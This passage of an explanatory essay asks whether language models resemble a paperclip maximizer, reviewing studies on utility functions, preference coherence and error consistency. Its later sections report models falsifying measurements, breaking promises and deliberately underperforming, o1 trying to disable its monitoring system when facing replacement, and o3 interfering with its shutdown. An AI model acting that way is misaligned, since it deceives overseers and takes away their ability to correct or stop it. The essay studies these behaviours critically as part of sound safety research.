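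*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* also argues that no machine could maximise a realistic utility function. If an answer is 500 words long and each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers, far too many to evaluate. But a paperclip maximizer only has to prefer the best action it has evaluated, and it can use shortcuts to decide which actions to evaluate.

### Do a model's choices fit one utility function?

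In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers.

Because models don't always answer the same way, the researchers gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is then

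P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) curve. If both variances are 1/2 and *x* is ahead by 1 on average, the model chooses *x* about 84% of the time. If *x* is ahead by 2, it does so about 98% of the time.

Larger models fitted this pattern better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a circle like the one with the tea, coffee and juice. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of the possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

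On this evidence, large models resemble the paperclip maximizer in having something like a utility function. However, an idealised person has one too, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that a model could satisfy every condition of coherence and still have a terrible utility function. The important comparison is between the outcomes each function favors, and here the models differ from the maximizer in several ways.

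The models' preferences cover politics, animals, money and human lives, so they are not narrow. They also show signs of satiation. When Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity of a good, a logarithmic curve often fitted the models' utilities very well. On such a curve, going from 10 units to 20 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000, though total utility has no upper limit.

The models also give weight to other beings, but sometimes in disturbing proportions. By these calculations, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. As for means, larger models tended to rate outcomes lower if they gave an AI coercive power, though a few capable models did not.

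The evidence on whether models prefer to keep their values is less comforting. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the models to compare these futures with other outcomes. Larger models tended to be more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences, and a paperclip maximizer would be averse to them too. But Mazeika and colleagues caution that these answers do not show that today's models actively resist attempts to change their values.

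Another of their results suggests that the preferences are not entirely stable over time. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and larger sums later closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, a pattern also common in people. Someone who discounts this way might choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, then switch to the $100 once it is available immediately. A paperclip maximizer would not reverse its plans just because time had passed.

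### Are these preferences as coherent as they look?

Fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices may be too easy a test. In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) checked whether the preferences held up when the outcomes changed slightly. They turned 100 of the outcomes into seven-step "ladders", with each step having more of whatever makes the outcome worth choosing. A ladder might run from a species barely surviving to it thriving. They compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers a species recovering a little to a new public library, it should not prefer the library to the species recovering completely.

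A ladder passed the test against a given statement if the model chose each step at least as often as every lower step. Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%. The lowest was 10.1%, for a model trained only to predict text, and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 set to reason through a problem before answering. Opus 4.6 had written most of the ladders, which may have raised its score.

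Larger models were not consistently more coherent, as the pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4 show.

| Size | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three but lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%. When researchers asked the models to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, the models picked the higher one about 97% of the time, so the failures did not come from confusion about which step was better.

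The test is strict, because even a drop from 50% to 48% anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. A curve that never falls still fitted the results closely, so the models' choices mostly moved in the right direction. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of the time on questions about life and species but only 39% of the time on questions about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing the disagreements in their training texts. If so, a model's inconsistency comes partly from learning many people's values, which makes it very unlike a paperclip maximizer.

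### Do models work for what they prefer?

A paperclip maximizer would write a better essay if the prize were a million paperclips and good writing made it more likely to win. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models do anything similar. They first had seven models choose between outcomes, then fitted utility functions that predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. In each prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

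| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An explicit call for effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

Offering a model something it had ranked highly made no reliable difference to the quality of its work, although the models could clearly do better when the prompt urged them to. In this they differ sharply from both a person and a paperclip maximizer. If a friend says she would much rather save the whales than the local cinema, we expect her to work harder for the whales.

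The models may have treated the sponsor's promise as fiction, so a real consequence might motivate them more. But they did not ignore the promises entirely, because they wrote worse entries for harmful causes. The researchers had chosen causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so that training seems to have affected the models' work more than the preferences they expressed in the choice test did. A ranking of outcomes may predict a model's answers without being a goal that the model acts to bring about.

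### Steady pursuit or a hot mess?

Mistakes can also show whether a system is pursuing the wrong goal. An archer whose arrows all land a foot to the left may be aiming at the wrong spot, while one whose arrows land everywhere is just inaccurate. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, used this idea to divide models' errors into two parts:

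error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues defined "error-incoherence" as the share of a model's total error that is variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The rest is bias, the consistent part. If a model's error is 0.10, of which 0.02 is variance, its error-incoherence is 20%. A better model might have an error of 0.02, of which 0.015 is variance, so its error-incoherence would be 75%. The better model makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are less consistent.

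The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. When a model reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of its errors came from inconsistency. This held even when comparing attempts at the same question. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were about as inconsistent as smaller models or slightly more so.

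Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that their measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. By that measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent, while a superhuman system with almost no errors could count as highly incoherent if the few it made were random. The critique adds that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones.

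One of the study's authors agreed in reply that the word had caused confusion, and that they had measured only whether errors were consistent across separate attempts. Sohl-Dickstein, another author, defended the approach, arguing that measured trends in errors should predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. This is a reasonable challenge to thought experiments such as the paperclip maximizer, but a trend predicts well only if researchers measure the right thing. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the inconsistent errors include at least three kinds with different causes, which need not follow the same trend.

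The tasks also limit what we can infer about goals from the results. Nearly all of them had a correct answer, and Hägele and colleagues did not think the models had learned the wrong objective for them. They warn that when developers do train a model on the wrong objective, consistent error could come to dominate as the model improves. An agent with a fixed goal can also produce inconsistent results. For example, a clumsy paperclip maximizer could ruin a different batch of wire each day while still wanting only paperclips.

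### What happens when someone gives a model a single goal?

Even if models don't start with a single goal, a user can tell them to pursue one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone alive tumours so that it can test millions of compounds at once. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it rejected the idea and replied that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

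Thorstad also asked GPT-4o about a much simpler system that had learned to open chests with keys. In places with many keys, the system collected keys and ignored the chests. GPT-4o called this a poor strategy because the game gave points only for opened chests. Thorstad takes such answers as evidence that language models understand what people mean well enough to avoid the crudest misreadings of instructions.

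In its answer about cancer, GPT-4o resembled a person more than a single-goal agent in two ways. Thorstad's instruction had not made curing cancer its only concern, and it rejected a means that Russell's machine would have used. But GPT-4o came out in 2024, and even Thorstad describes it as far from the best model. A stated refusal is also weak evidence of how a model would act. Zhou and Ackerman found that models' stated preferences did not carry over to their work. A paperclip maximizer would also refuse if a shocking answer might lead someone to switch it off.

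Tests in which models can act are less reassuring. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes falsified measurements or broke explicit promises, though less often than the earlier model o3. Strong statements in its instructions, such as that it had only one goal, significantly affected how deceptively it behaved. In some tests it deliberately performed badly to avoid losing abilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. An instruction may therefore make a model less scrupulous without removing its other values.

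*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews several experiments in which models acted to protect a goal or to keep running. In one, researchers gave the model o1 a strong goal instruction, and it learned that its developers planned to replace it. It tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5% of tests, but in fewer than 1% without that instruction. In another, o3 interfered with its own shutdown in 79 of 100 attempts to finish a set of maths problems, but in only 7 of 100 when the researchers told it to allow the shutdown. Claude and Gemini models nearly always complied with the shutdown.

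Chin stresses that researchers designed these situations to provoke rare behaviour, often by removing the acceptable ways out, and that none of the results show a drive to survive like an animal's. The results fit the theory of instrumental convergence but are weaker evidence for a fixed terminal goal. The models' goals came from their instructions, so a different prompt would have given the same model a different goal. Adding one sentence permitting the shutdown also changed what o3 did in most cases. Such a sentence would change a paperclip maximizer's behaviour only if it affected how many paperclips the maximizer expected.

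Training might still make models more like the maximizer. According to Chin, Palisade Research, which ran the shutdown experiment, suggested that rewarding models for correct answers in mathematics and coding may teach them to work around obstacles, including instructions. Persistence also makes a model useful for long projects, so developers have reason to encourage it.

### Does human-like talk make intuitions more reliable?

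People readily take a language model's apologies, jokes or claims to be upset by a question as signs of a mind like their own. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements back into questions. Many users thought it understood them, and some asked to talk to it in private. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* traces this reaction to a habit of quickly inferring beliefs and feelings, which helped our ancestors deal with one another but which people also apply to things without minds, such as thunderstorms.

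Some of these inferences are better justified for today's models than they were for ELIZA. Today's models learned from human writing, so human intuitions are a fairly good guide to how they will interpret a request. Someone who asks a model to make dinner from whatever is in the kitchen can expect it to understand that the pet cat is not an ingredient. People can also often predict a model's answer by imagining what a helpful person would say, because the model learned from people's answers to similar questions.

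Intuitions about motives are more likely to mislead. When a person says they care about something, we infer that they will work for it, make consistent choices about it, and still care tomorrow. The experiments with the competition and the ladders show that the first two inferences can fail for a language model. The third is doubtful too. A conversation that upsets a person may affect how they treat the next person they meet. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* points out that when a model says it is upset, the only trace is in the record of that conversation, and a user who starts a new conversation gets a model unchanged by the first.

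People can improve on these intuitions with practice. Someone who works with the same model every day gets quick feedback on many of its answers and may learn where it tends to go wrong. But developers often replace one model with another, so the regularity that Kahneman and Klein require may not last. The new model may make quite different mistakes, even if it apologises for them in the same words.
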